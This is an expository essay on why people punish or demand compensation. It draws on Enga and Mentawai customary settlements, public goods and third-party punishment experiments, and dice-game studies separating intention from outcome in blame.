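The Enga are about half a million people who grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) reports on 333 cases from three village courts and analyses 311 of them in detail. The state set up these courts in the 1980s, but local magistrates run them according to custom. Hearings last one to three hours and take place outdoors, before a crowd of 30 to more than 200 people.

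In 46% of the 333 Enga cases, someone had already responded with violence before the dispute reached the village court. Village courts can impose up to six months in jail, but no magistrate recommended jail or called the police in any of these cases. The magistrates ordered compensation and left it to the community to carry out the order.

Outsiders matter more here than among the Mentawai. They testify, comment on the settlement and help the offender pay. In one case, a young man who drank and smoked marijuana had neglected his family, and his wife wanted a divorce. A leader in the crowd said that, like the young man, he had lost his father early, and put down 160 kina to compensate the wife and give the young man a second chance.

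Wiessner followed up 42 cases to see who had paid. The victim received more than the court had ordered in 27 of them and less in 10. Distant relatives and unrelated people made up 39% of the main helpers. Some were returning past help or building a reputation, and many wanted to end the trouble.

Someone who helps pay the compensation an offender owes is doing almost the opposite of punishing, since the offence then costs the offender less. This would be strange if outsiders mainly wanted to deter wrongdoing. But repeat offenders get little help, and in three of the 42 cases nobody helped at all, because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or had offended before. Withholding help costs the community nothing and leaves the offender with the whole debt.

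### Where the two records disagree

In both societies, the victim usually receives some compensation, outsiders rarely punish, and the amount paid depends partly on how well the two sides get along. The societies differ most clearly in the penalty. Enga magistrates try to cover the loss and add nothing for theft or negligence, because a surcharge might look like taking sides, while the Mentawai aim for a payment of twice the loss.

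The two societies also treat intention differently. The Enga usually ignore it when they set compensation, since someone has to repair the harm either way. The Mentawai say it matters, but in practice they treat most accidental killings of livestock as deliberate. This poses a problem for Gibson's view that people judged intentions from the start because intentions show who will make a good partner. Gibson could reply that compensation is about who should bear the loss. The Enga do consider an offender's record when they decide whether to help, which is much more like choosing a partner.

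Both studies leave open the possibility that outsiders sometimes need to punish. Singh and Garfield contrast their cases, which are mostly private wrongs such as theft and adultery, with research on the Turkana, East African herders among whom outsiders punish men who desert or show cowardice in raids. Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, offer a reason for the difference. Cooperation in a group breaks down if nobody punishes free riders, but two people can keep cooperating without punishment if each can find another partner.

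The Mentawai almost never demand a tulou payment from someone who fails to share food, which fits the restoration hypothesis badly. Food sharing is one of their main forms of cooperation, perhaps the most important. People may respond by sharing less with the offender next time, but if payments exist to repair cooperation, one would still expect them in these cases.

### Punishment in other societies

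Two societies are a small sample, and Fitouchi and Singh's own third case partly contradicts their predictions. They coded 91 offences among the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Plains, from accounts that old people gave in 1935. They had predicted that victims would prefer compensation to simply harming the offender, but offenders suffered plain harm in 46% of cases and victims received something in only 25%. Their prediction about outsiders was more accurate. Outsiders punished or credibly threatened to punish in 8 cases, but tried to stop fights or make peace in 34.

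In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), Garfield, Ringen and colleagues compared ethnographic documents on 131 largely non-industrial societies. They looked for five kinds of violation (adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food rules) and four kinds of punishment. Physical punishment appeared in 38% of the documents, material punishment such as fines in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%.

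Material punishment was more common where people stored food, presumably because stored goods give an offender something to give as compensation. Execution was somewhat more common in societies with social classes. Punishment through reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Societies with shared cultural ancestry were not much more alike in how they punished, which suggests that these practices change fairly quickly.

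These figures describe what ethnographers wrote down. Longer documents contained more evidence of every kind of punishment, so the researchers had to adjust for length. The five violations also exclude most theft and assault, which make up much of the Enga courts' caseload.

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, found third-party punishment in about 94% of 60 societies. This seems to contradict the Mentawai study, which Garfield also worked on. Much of the conflict comes from definitions. The later study counts anyone other than the victim as a third party, so a Mentawai man who demands a pig on his cousin's behalf would qualify. It also counts ridicule as punishment, and Enga crowds ridiculed or swore at people in 11% of the cases Wiessner analysed.

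Definitions don't fully resolve the conflict, since nearly all of the 60 societies had some punishment on behalf of the wider community. But a society counted if it had just two confirmed passages, so this result shows only that such punishment happens. The Mentawai and Enga studies show how often it follows an ordinary wrong. Both results can be true, but the frequency matters more for explaining how people get along from day to day.

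### What a stolen pig costs

Suppose a man steals a neighbour's pig, and that future cooperation is worth three pigs to each of them, while a feud would make each lose the equivalent of two. The outcomes for each, counted in pigs, are as follows.

| Outcome | Owner | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| The thief keeps the pig and they feud | −3 | −1 |
| The thief replaces the pig and they cooperate | 3 | 3 |
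| The thief pays double and they cooperate | 4 | 2 |

Both men do better with either settlement than with a feud. The thief would gain from settling for any compensation below five pigs, and the owner would gain even from settling for nothing. So the wish to cooperate again explains why they settle, but it leaves a wide range of possible amounts.

Fitouchi and Singh explain the second pig by the risk of another theft. If a thief who is caught only has to return what he took, he loses nothing by trying. Double payment removes the expected profit if owners catch at least half of all thieves. This follows the economists' rule about detection, which Sunstein's subjects ignored. The Mentawai even demand more compensation for hidden offences, although this may be because they think hiding a theft makes it worse.

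In practice, payments only loosely match the value of the loss. In 42 cases where Fitouchi and Singh could compare the two, that value explained only about 27% of the variation in payments.

In one such dispute that Singh watched, a man named Alei Manai had paid his great-uncle, Teu Rara, to find him a pig. After killing it and sharing out the meat, Alei Manai began to suspect that the pig had already been his. He politely asked only for a replacement, since asking for a tulou would have been ruder. Teu Rara offered to undergo a ritual that is supposed to kill liars, but said that if they went through with it, the survivor should have nothing more to do with the other. The two men were the only members of their clan in the community, and Alei Manai dropped the claim.

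Nobody ever established whose pig it was. The case shows that when a relationship is worth more than the pig, the person more willing to end the relationship gains. A payment that depends on bargaining power in this way can keep the peace even if it is unfair.

A story that one Mentawai kin group tells about its ancestors may have changed in the telling, but it shows what the Mentawai think can happen when people refuse to pay compensation. Members of another clan shot a pig belonging to a man named Emeiboblo. He sent negotiators to ask for a replacement, and the clan refused, giving no reason except that they did not want to pay. Emeiboblo killed two of them and fled.

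### How much the thief cares about the owner

Fitouchi and Singh assume that a victim wants revenge, and explain payment as a way to satisfy that wish safely. Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, try to explain the victim's anger itself. They argue that people's reactions to crime come partly from mental mechanisms that evolved to defend them against exploitation. On this theory, a wrong reveals how much weight the offender gives to the victim's welfare compared with the offender's own. Anger and punishment serve to raise that weight, which is why the theory is called "recalibrational".

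If *w* is the weight a thief gives the owner's loss relative to his own gain, he will steal only if his gain, *b*, is greater than *w* times the owner's loss, *c*. The theft therefore shows that *w* is less than *b*/*c*. If the owner loses 6 and the thief gains 6, *w* could be anything below 1. If the thief gains only 1, *w* must be below one-sixth. The owner loses the same amount either way, but the second theft is stronger evidence that the thief cares little about him.

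The theory therefore predicts more anger at the thief who gained less. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in a set of 23 experiments across six cultures. People were also angrier when the offender had targeted them specifically.

Punishment can make an offender give more weight to the victim's welfare, but it may also drive away someone worth keeping. Petersen (2012) argues that people therefore react more strongly to more serious wrongs, but decide whether to punish or repair the relationship based on the offender's expected value as a future partner. This fits Enga practice well. The Enga have a saying, "You need a person", and Wiessner reports that they see punishment as a double loss, because the victim gets nothing back and the community may lose someone useful.

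The Mentawai fit the theory less neatly because their payments both repair the loss and penalise the offender, who is often a valued neighbour. The theory can allow for mixed responses, but then it predicts less about what a particular victim will ask for.

### Whether the payment feels deserved

Restoring cooperation explains a good deal about when and how much people pay. It explains less well why people believe the victim has a right to payment, because they can hold that belief without being paid and can pay without holding it. Alei Manai gave up his pig to keep his relationship with his great-uncle, but his reasons don't suggest he thought a thief would owe him nothing. In another Mentawai case, a woman visiting a different community left a token to announce her visit during a burial. Her own community thought this acceptable, but her hosts were offended and demanded a tulou. Her brothers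 paid, although they didn't think she had done anything wrong.

The feeling that someone owes a payment may come from a concern with fairness. *The Restorative Logic of Punishment* argues that people punish to restore fairness between offender and victim, not to support cooperation in the group. This would explain why it is acceptable for an Enga leader to help compensate a stranger's wife on her husband's behalf. The leader's money makes up her loss as well as her husband's would, but it should do little good if the purpose were to make her husband value her more.

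The experiments on anger suggest otherwise. If anger responded to an unfair balance between two people, a thief who gained a lot should cause more anger than one who gained little, but Sell and colleagues found the reverse. Perhaps victims want both to get back what they lost and to be sure that the offender will treat them better, and the two halves of a tulou correspond to these aims. But the Enga usually leave out the second half, and both sides were still satisfied in 56% of the cases Wiessner analysed.

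In another 19%, the defendant was satisfied but the complainant was not, usually because the complainant wanted more. These complainants still felt they were owed something after the settlement. If that feeling existed only to bring about a settlement, it should have faded once they had one.

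## A money game in which players can punish free riders

Alei Manai and his great-uncle had to go on living in the same small community, and that alone could explain why one of them backed down. A laboratory experiment can remove that reason by using strangers who will never meet again. If they still pay to punish a cheat, they aren't doing it to preserve a useful relationship.

Economists usually study free riding with the *public goods game*. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their money.

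The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), they found that players punished free riders heavily although they gained no money by it. The further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard, the heavier the punishment was.

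In their best-known experiment, published in 2002, 240 students in Zurich played in groups of four for six rounds with punishment and six without. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two people met twice. Without punishment, contributions fell, and by the last round about three-quarters of the players were putting in five or fewer of their 20 units. With punishment, contributions rose until more than three-quarters were putting in 15 or more. Players said that free riding made them angry, and Fehr and Gächter concluded that this anger moved them to punish.

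### Four units to cancel a gain of twelve

Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to every player. If *c* is a player's contribution and *C* is the group's total, the player ends the first stage with 20 − *c* + 0.4*C*. A player who contributes a unit therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which reports a later experiment with the same stakes, gives the main payoffs. If all four players contribute everything, each ends up with 32 units. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, the free rider has 44 and the others have 24, so free riding gains that player 12 units. In the second stage, each unit a player spends on punishment removes three from the target, so four units cancel the gain.

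| What happens | Free rider | First contributor | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| The first contributor spends four units | 32 | 20 | 24 |
| The three contributors split the cost | 32 | 22.67 | 22.67 |

A contributor who pays for all the punishment ends with 20 units, the same as everyone would have had if nobody had contributed. The other two contributors, who pay for none, keep 24.

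A player who punished alone could still gain if the same four people played again. If the free rider reformed, each of the others would earn 8 more in the next round, twice what the punisher spent. But they would earn those 8 units no matter who punished. As Price (2002) points out, punishment is a public good, so everyone has an incentive to let others provide it. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, that incentive was stronger because any benefit from reforming a free rider went to strangers.

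Punishment also costs the group money. The punisher spends four units and the free rider loses 12, so the group loses 16. A free rider who reforms adds 12 units a round to the group's total, so the group comes out ahead only if the reform lasts at least two rounds. If everybody believes the threat of punishment, nobody has to be punished and the group loses nothing.

### Why anyone would pay

To solve this second-order problem, Mameli proposed that people get angry at those who don't get angry, and Fischborn described a pair of hunters who attack only together. Other explanations rely on competition between groups, wider coordination, or what a punisher gains from being seen to punish.

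Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and others have modelled competition between groups. Punishers do worse than other contributors in their own group, but a group with punishers does better than one without them, and may expand or attract imitators. The punishers' disadvantage also shrinks as free riders become rare. If a free rider turns up once in fifty rounds, someone who always pays the four units to punish loses an average of only 0.08 units a round. Punishment is hard to establish, though, because the first punishers in a group full of free riders would be paying all the time. Groups must also stay different from one another long enough for the competition to matter. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues found that societies with shared ancestry did not punish in very similar ways, which is a slight difficulty for this explanation, although their data concern kinds of penalty and not willingness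 to punish.

Punishment can get started more easily if the punishers coordinate. Suppose each of the three contributors will pay a third of the cost, but only if the other two do too. Anyone who holds back saves 1.33 units, but the free rider then goes unpunished, which could cost them 8 units in the next round. If there are too few willing punishers, they do nothing and lose nothing. This works only if the group stays together and its members can tell who is ready to act. Fehr and Gächter's students punished free riders even though neither condition held.

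Punishers might instead make up their losses by gaining the trust of people who are watching. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models this as a choice of partner. A "Signaller" decides whether to punish someone else's selfishness, and a "Chooser" then decides whether to accept the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy and others would exploit the Chooser, who cannot tell them apart. The model assumes that trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing. They benefit more from deterring harm to others, for instance because a grateful victim may reward them, and they tend to have more partners to protect them from revenge.

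Let *b* be the chance that a random Signaller is trustworthy times what the Chooser would gain from such a partner. Let *c* be the chance that the Signaller is an exploiter times what the Chooser would lose. The Chooser gains on average by accepting punishers if trustworthy people are more than *c*/*b* times as likely as exploiters to lose little by punishing. In one simulation, *c* was twice *b*, so a Chooser who accepted strangers at random would lose on average. But trustworthy people were four times as likely as exploiters to lose little by punishing, so accepting punishers was worthwhile.

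Jordan and colleagues then tested the model online. Signallers could pay to punish a selfish player, and Choosers afterwards decided how much money to entrust to them. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. The extra trust was justified, because punishers returned 8 percentage points more. When Signallers also had a chance to share money with someone, the proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishing no longer predicted how much they would return. Sharing was a much better sign of trustworthiness than punishing.

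If people punished only to deter selfishness, a chance to share should not have changed how much they punished. Some players may have felt that they had already done their part, but the result fits what happens in the Enga courts. Outsiders there can show good character by helping to pay the compensation, and they do this far more readily than they punish.

Fehr and Gächter's players had no lasting identity in the game, so they could not gain a reputation. A defender of the reputation account can say that people follow a rule of thumb that someone is usually watching, which was a safe assumption in a small band. That is plausible, but it means anonymous punishment is no longer evidence against the account.

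### Anger and blame as signals

Philosophers have used the same idea to explain blame. Shoemaker and Vargas (2019), in *Moral torch fishing*, argue that the many kinds of blame belong together because their function is to signal the blamer's commitment to a set of norms. McGeer (2013), in *Civilizing Blame*, traces blame to anger. As Barber (2017) explains this view in *Towards a Psychologically and Normatively Plausible Account of Blame*, anger is a fast, involuntary response that registers a broken norm and prepares a person to act against whoever broke it. Selection favoured anger because social species depended on their members keeping to norms, and a visibly angry person shows others that breaking one will have consequences. As people became better at working out what others think and intend, their anger became more discriminating. We can now withhold blame when we learn that a harm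 was an accident, and we want wrongdoers to change the attitudes behind what they did.

In *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, Piovarchy considers what blame would do as a signal in a public goods game. Most players will contribute if they are assured that enough others will, but a few will cheat whatever the others do unless they are threatened. Blame provides both the assurance and the threat, because it shows that the blamer follows the norm and will act against people who don't. Without blame, a few cheats can lead other players to stop contributing one after another. A player who gives up after seeing three free riders becomes the fourth, and a player who would give up at four then stops contributing too.

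Blaming someone can harm the blamer, for example through retaliation or the loss of a useful partner. Blame is a credible signal of commitment because an insincere person loses more by blaming than a sincere one does. Refusing to deal with a thief is a small sacrifice for someone who hates theft and a larger one for someone who would happily buy the stolen goods. Piovarchy uses this to explain why people object to hypocrites. A hypocrite blames others without having the commitment, and if many people did so, observers would stop trusting the signal.

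Much blame seems too easy to express to work like this. In a village where everyone condemns theft, even a thief can condemn it safely. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* accepts that expressions of blame and praise are often "cheap talk", but argues that they become costly signals where people disagree about morality. The signalling account is therefore weakest where a norm is most widely accepted, yet people still blame thieves in such places. It also has trouble explaining unexpressed resentment, since nobody receives the signal.

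### When punishment makes things worse

A signal of commitment to a norm works whether or not the norm is good. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the game in which every contribution made the group poorer. Players contributed more when others could punish them, so the group lost more. DeScioli would expect this, since under his side-taking hypothesis people can unite behind almost any rule.

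Players also punish people who contribute. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with students in cities around the world. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that groups in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate, but that groups in Muscat and some other places did not. It suggests that the difference comes from whether people's well-being depends more on their rank within the group or on how well the whole group does. A player who spends one unit to remove three from another makes both of them poorer, but gains two units relative to the target.

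*Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* (Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer, 2016) compared how punishment and being watched affect cooperation. The players were Teop people in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, where informal leaders called Big Men settle disputes and uphold custom. Each player could keep 10 kina or give it to an anonymous partner, who would then receive 20. Without punishment or an observer, 47% gave. When a Big Man from the player's own village watched, 64% gave. When players could punish each other, the share who gave was three or four percentage points lower than when a Big Man watched.

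Their earnings differed greatly. Players had 4 extra kina to spend on punishment and spent 57% of this money on average. Each kina spent took 5 from the partner. Punishment therefore destroyed more than 10 kina per player, while the extra giving could have added little more than 1. Average earnings were higher than in the plain game only when a Big Man from the village watched and nobody could punish. About 60% of cooperative players faced punishment, and Grimalda and colleagues think spite is the most likely reason.

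The Teop also spent less on punishment when the Big Man was watching, particularly against partners who had kept their money. If people punish to improve their reputation, one might expect them to punish more in front of an important man. Jordan and colleagues can fairly reply that the Big Man could also see whether a player gave, and that giving is a better signal than punishing.

These losses come from a game played once, but most of the benefit of punishment comes later. When Gächter and colleagues extended the public goods game to fifty rounds, groups that could punish eventually earned more than groups that could not. We would expect this from the arithmetic above if free riders reform and stay reformed.

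But the usual design also protects punishers, because their targets cannot retaliate. Suppose the free rider who lost 12 units could spend 4 units on revenge. The lone punisher would fall from 20 units to 8, while the free rider would still have 28. In a village, people generally know who punished them, so it is not surprising that the Ju/'hoansi mostly punish in coalitions.

### Paying people to punish

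One way to address the second-order problem is to pay people to punish. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tried this with Americans recruited online. In their game, one player has $20 and must either keep it all or split it equally with a second player, who has no say. A third player can then remove money from the first. Some third players received a bonus for doing so, and the first player knew about the bonus but not its size.

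In a single-round experiment with 950 people, about 58% shared when there was no punisher and 59% when there was an unpaid one. With a paid punisher, only 49% shared. It made no clear difference whether the punisher could remove $5 or $10.

In a second experiment, which lasted twelve rounds, paid punishers earned a five-cent bonus each time they punished someone. The bonus led them to punish more selfish choices (72%, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers) and more players who had shared (23%, compared with 8%). Sharing held steady when unpaid punishers joined the game but dropped when paid ones joined.

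The penalties alone cannot explain this drop. When the punisher could remove $10, keeping the money was worth an average of $14.90 under an unpaid punisher, and sharing was worth $9.20. Under a paid punisher, keeping was worth $12.80 and sharing $7.70. The advantage of keeping the money therefore shrank from $5.70 to $5.10, so someone who cared only about money had slightly more reason to share under a paid punisher. Sharing also fell in the first round with paid punishers, before players could have learned how those punishers behaved.

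Players may have expected paid punishers to distinguish less between selfish and fair choices than they actually did. Alam and Rai tested this in a third experiment by programming the punishers to punish every selfish choice and no fair one. First players ended with $10 whatever they chose, so sharing cost them nothing. They shared increasingly often over eight rounds, but those who believed their punisher was paid continued to share less often than the others, and the gap did not appear to narrow.

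The gap did disappear in a fourth experiment, when the rules allowed punishers to remove money only from players who had kept everything.

Alam and Rai asked 399 people in the role of the second player, who benefits from sharing, to choose the conditions that would earn them most. The most common choice was a paid punisher, at 42.5%, while a third chose no punisher and about a quarter chose an unpaid one. Most of those who chose a paid punisher also chose the larger penalty. Based on how first players had behaved in the first experiment, that combination would earn them less on average ($4.73) than having no punisher ($5.84).

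Their mistake came from plausible reasoning. In a separate survey, 89% of people correctly expected a bonus to produce more punishment. But 85% also expected the presence of a punisher to produce more sharing, which it did not do in the single-round game. Putting the two together, 63% thought a paid punisher would earn the second player more.

People's views also depended on which player they imagined being. Of those who imagined being the second player, 78% thought that first players cared more about money than about fair treatment, compared with 49% of those who imagined being the first player. The people who want protection from selfishness therefore seem to misjudge how the people they want controlled will react.

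### A price and a message

Punishment encourages good behaviour only if people can avoid it by behaving well. When they can, a simple economic view predicts that a selfish act becomes less attractive as the penalty rises. But a player who expects to lose $10 either way gains nothing by sharing. Fear of being punished even for sharing may explain part of Alam and Rai's result. The fourth experiment, which ruled out punishment for sharing, is consistent with this explanation.

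The third experiment is harder to explain as a response to price, since players with paid and unpaid punishers had the same experience for eight rounds. Alam and Rai think that players also infer from punishment what the punisher wants and what the rules are. An unpaid punisher, who gets no bonus for penalising selfishness, seems to mean that people should share, while a paid one may only want the bonus. In their last survey, 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher thought the point of the game was to earn as much as possible, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the drop in sharing comes from this change in the apparent rules and how much from fear of unfair punishment.

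If punishment is partly a message, the Enga magistrates' refusal to add a surcharge makes more sense, because a court that seems to take sides loses much of its power to tell people what is right. The second pig lets Mentawai victims profit from an accusation. This might make their neighbours doubt their motives, but the payments mostly seem to settle disputes. The victims' motives may be clear enough because they have lost something, whereas the punishers in Alam and Rai's game had lost nothing.

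The finding supports the signalling accounts in one respect, because rewarding people for punishing weakened punishment as a signal. But it also poses a problem for them. If Jordan and colleagues are right, punishers often profit through their reputations, so a wrongdoer who suspects that a critic is showing off has much the same reason for distrust as a player facing a paid punisher. Alam and Rai leave to later research whether rewards such as social approval have the same harmful effect as money.

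Paying punishers also doesn't solve the second-order problem. Alam and Rai could restore sharing with a rule that stopped punishers from taking money from fair players. In a real group, someone would have to enforce that rule on the punishers, and everyone would again prefer to leave that to someone else.

Alam and Rai also raise the possibility that punishment spreads through a culture because people believe it works, whether or not it does. The players who chose severe, paid punishers acted on such a belief, and it cost them almost a fifth of their expected earnings. If groups keep a form of punishment because they believe it works, its function cannot be to promote cooperation, because its effect on cooperation would not be what keeps it going.

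## A dice game that separates intention from outcome

Players in Fehr and Gächter's game always contributed exactly what they intended to the common pot, so we can't tell whether punishers were angry about what a free rider intended or about the money they had lost. Outside the laboratory, results often differ from what people intended. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, imagine two brothers, both bad shots, whose rival has insulted their family. Jon aims at the man's heart and misses. Matt aims over the man's shoulder to frighten him, and kills him. In Massachusetts, Jon could expect five to ten years in prison for attempted murder and Matt a mandatory life sentence, although only Jon wanted to kill the man.

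Accidents like Matt's happen because people only partly control what they do, and they are hard to judge because observers can only partly see other people's intentions. If responsibility judgment is a tool for coping with both limits, people should treat accidents differently depending on their goal. An accident could matter more when the goal is to change someone's behavior (partner control) than when it is to predict that behavior in order to choose a partner (partner choice).

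### Three dice and ten dollars

In Cushman and colleagues' game, one player (the roller) divides $10 with another (the responder) by picking one of three dice to roll. On the first die, four faces give the roller everything, one splits the money equally and one gives the responder everything. The second die has four faces for an equal split, and the third has four for giving the responder everything. Picking the first die therefore suggests fairly clearly that the roller wants the money, but any die can produce any of the three results.

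The responder could then add up to $9 to the roller's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost. The experimenters spoke only of "additions and subtractions", and told both players that the response would take effect in one game out of ten. A selfish choice therefore carried little risk, so a roller who picked the fair die was probably not trying to avoid a penalty. Responders wrote down in advance what they would do for each of the nine combinations of die and result.

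Thirty pairs played this version. Five responders gave the full $9 whatever happened. Of the other 25, 11 responded to the result alone, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded to the choice alone. On average, a selfish result cost the roller $4.29 compared with an equal split, while picking the selfish die rather than the fair one cost $1.47. Misunderstanding the dice does not explain this pattern, because when responders guessed which die the roller would pick, 28 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most likely result.

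Part of the $4.29 has little to do with blame. A selfish result leaves one player with $10 and the other with nothing, and a responder may simply want to narrow the gap. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues had another thirty pairs play with a single die on which all three results were equally likely, so the roller chose nothing. Responders still treated rollers $2.17 worse after a selfish result than after an equal split. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the roller had some control. Adding the $1.47 for intention to the full $4.29 gives $5.76, very close to the $5.77 that a selfish split cost players in a third group, who chose the split directly.

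So about half of the effect of results is levelling, and comparing $4.29 with $1.47 makes people seem to care less about intentions than they did. Even so, the $2.12 is puzzling, because responders knew which die the roller had picked and still held the roller responsible for how it landed.

Responders treated good results differently from bad ones. They were more generous after a generous result, but by the same amount even when the roller had no control over it, and they did not clearly reward rollers more for picking the generous die than for picking the fair one. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people see no need to change a partner who is already behaving well. Kupfer et al. add that praise, unlike blame, rarely provokes retaliation, so people can give it on weaker evidence with little risk.

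### Punishing a partner or leaving

In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) simplified the game and gave some responders a different decision. The roller now divided $4 using one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-in-three chance of giving the roller everything and otherwise split the money equally. The fair die reversed those chances. One group of 31 responders could add or take away up to $2, with a one-in-twelve chance that the change would take effect. Another 31 decided whether to play a second round with the same roller or switch to a new one.

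| What responders took into account | Adding or taking money | Staying or switching |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of die | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| The result | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Neither | 12 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Some responders used both kinds of information, so the columns add up to more than 31. Punishers used intention and result equally often, while people deciding whether to keep a partner relied overwhelmingly on intention. Gibson's account of early hunters depends on the finding about keeping a partner, because it assumes that people watch intentions to pick good partners.

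The groups were small, and the comparison depends on whether we include the twelve responders who ignored both intention and result. Nine of them gave the full $2 every time, and one explained that it cost her nothing to be generous. Without the twelve, punishers clearly used the result more than the others did (74% against 29%), but the difference in the use of intention could be due to chance. With them, the difference in the use of intention is clear (45% against 77%), but the difference in the use of results could be due to chance. Martin and Cushman also asked the rollers what they would have done as responders. When those hypothetical answers are added, both differences are clear with or without the people who ignored both.

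Taking $2 from a roller who has just won $4 brings the two players' earnings closer together, while switching partners does not. Punishers may therefore have responded to outcomes partly because they wanted to make earnings more equal. This experiment had no version with a random die to measure that motive.

*Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2014) largely removes that worry. In one of its experiments, 351 students at Indiana University played a public goods game with four automated players. The computer randomly raised or lowered each contribution by two to four points, and everyone saw both the intended and the actual amount. Students could fine another player at a small cost to themselves, or expel that player at no cost. Fines followed actual contributions more closely than intended ones, while expulsions followed intended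 contributions more closely. The analysis controlled for how much more the other player had earned, so a wish to even out earnings is unlikely to explain the pattern on its own.

### What one bad result tells a partner

In these games, everyone can see which die the roller picked. In real life, intentions are more often hidden, and a bad result is then some evidence of what the person intended. The two dice in the later game illustrate how strong that evidence can be.

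If the responder cannot see which die the roller picked and thinks both choices equally likely, a selfish result means there is a 2/3 chance that the choice was selfish. Among 600 rollers split evenly between the dice, 200 of the 300 who picked the selfish die would get a selfish result, as would 100 of the 300 who picked the fair one. If the roller keeps the same die and gets a second selfish result, the chance rises to 4/5, because each selfish result doubles the odds of a selfish choice and each equal split halves them. It takes five selfish results in a row to raise the chance above 95%.

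Once the responder sees the die, the result adds nothing. A roller who picked the fair die did so whether or not it landed badly, and the next throw does not depend on the last one. If rollers stick to their dice, the responder's prospects for the next round look like this:

| What the responder knows | Chance of a selfish choice | Responder's expected share next round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | $1.00 |
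| One selfish result, die hidden | 2/3 | $0.89 |
| Two selfish results, die hidden | 4/5 | $0.80 |
| The roller picked the selfish die | 1 | $0.67 |
| The roller picked the fair die | 0 | $1.33 |

A new partner is worth $1.00 on average. When the die is hidden, a responder does slightly better by leaving after one bad result, although one time in three the partner had tried to be fair. When the die is visible, a responder who leaves a partner who tried to be fair but was unlucky gives up about 33 cents. Most of the responders who could switch stayed with such partners.

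The calculation depends on what people expect at the start. Of the 28 rollers who faced possible fines, 23 picked the selfish die. A responder who knew this would put the initial chance of a selfish choice at 82%. One selfish result would raise it to 90%, and one equal split would lower it only to 70%. When people already expect others to be selfish, good behaviour that might have been luck does little to change their minds.

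Judging by results is a reasonable quick rule when intentions are hidden, and it helps against people who pass off deliberate harm as an accident. Cushman and colleagues mention protection against deception as one possible reason people judge this way. But a liar also makes a bad partner. If people attended to results mainly because intentions are easy to fake, they should have done so just as much when choosing whom to play with, and they did not.

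### Blame as a change in expectations

The responder also learns more from a surprising choice of die. In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues built a model of responsibility around this idea. In the model, people blame someone for a bad result to the extent that the act lowers their expectations of that person in future, and give credit for a good result to the extent that the act raises them. They also consider how close the act came to deciding the result.

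The model addresses a disagreement in earlier research. Most theories predicted that people get more credit or blame for unexpected acts, but some experiments had found more credit for expected ones. Gerstenberg and colleagues asked 83 people to judge either goalkeepers, who knew which way each striker usually shot, or game-show contestants, who had to guess where a two-coloured spinner would stop. Goalkeepers got more credit for saving a shot by diving the unlikely way than the likely way, but contestants got less credit for correctly calling the unlikely colour than the likely one. When they failed, both got more blame if they had chosen the unlikely option.

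An unlikely success suggests that a goalkeeper is skilled, because a good one may read the striker's movements, but that a contestant made a foolish bet and got lucky. A second experiment quantified this difference by describing three types of player. By the model's estimate, skilled goalkeepers save 81% of shots, average ones 58% and unskilled ones 19%. After an unlikely save, participants on average gave the goalkeeper a 62% chance of being skilled and a 12% chance of being unskilled. If they had initially thought all three types equally likely, the share of future shots they expected him to save would have risen from 53% to 68%. The same calculation for a contestant's lucky guess gives a rise of about 8 percentage points instead of 15.

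A third experiment varied whether a person's choice affected the outcome. A gardener uses a fertilizer that works 30% of the time instead of one that works 70% of the time, and the flower fails to grow. In one version the better fertilizer would have worked, and in the other the flower would have failed anyway. Participants judged the gardener's ability similarly in both cases, but they blamed the gardener more when the better fertilizer would have worked.

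The model's formula for these judgments is

responsibility = *a* + *w*₁ × (change in expected success) + *w*₂ × 1/(*N* + 1),

where *a*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are constants fitted to the data. *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's act to decide the result. If a candidate wins by five votes to two, no single supporter decided the election, but any of them would have done so if one other supporter had switched sides. *N* is therefore 1, and each supporter scores one half. Across the second and third experiments, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings. The correlation fell to 0.70 with only the change in expectations and to 0.63 with only the difference the act made.

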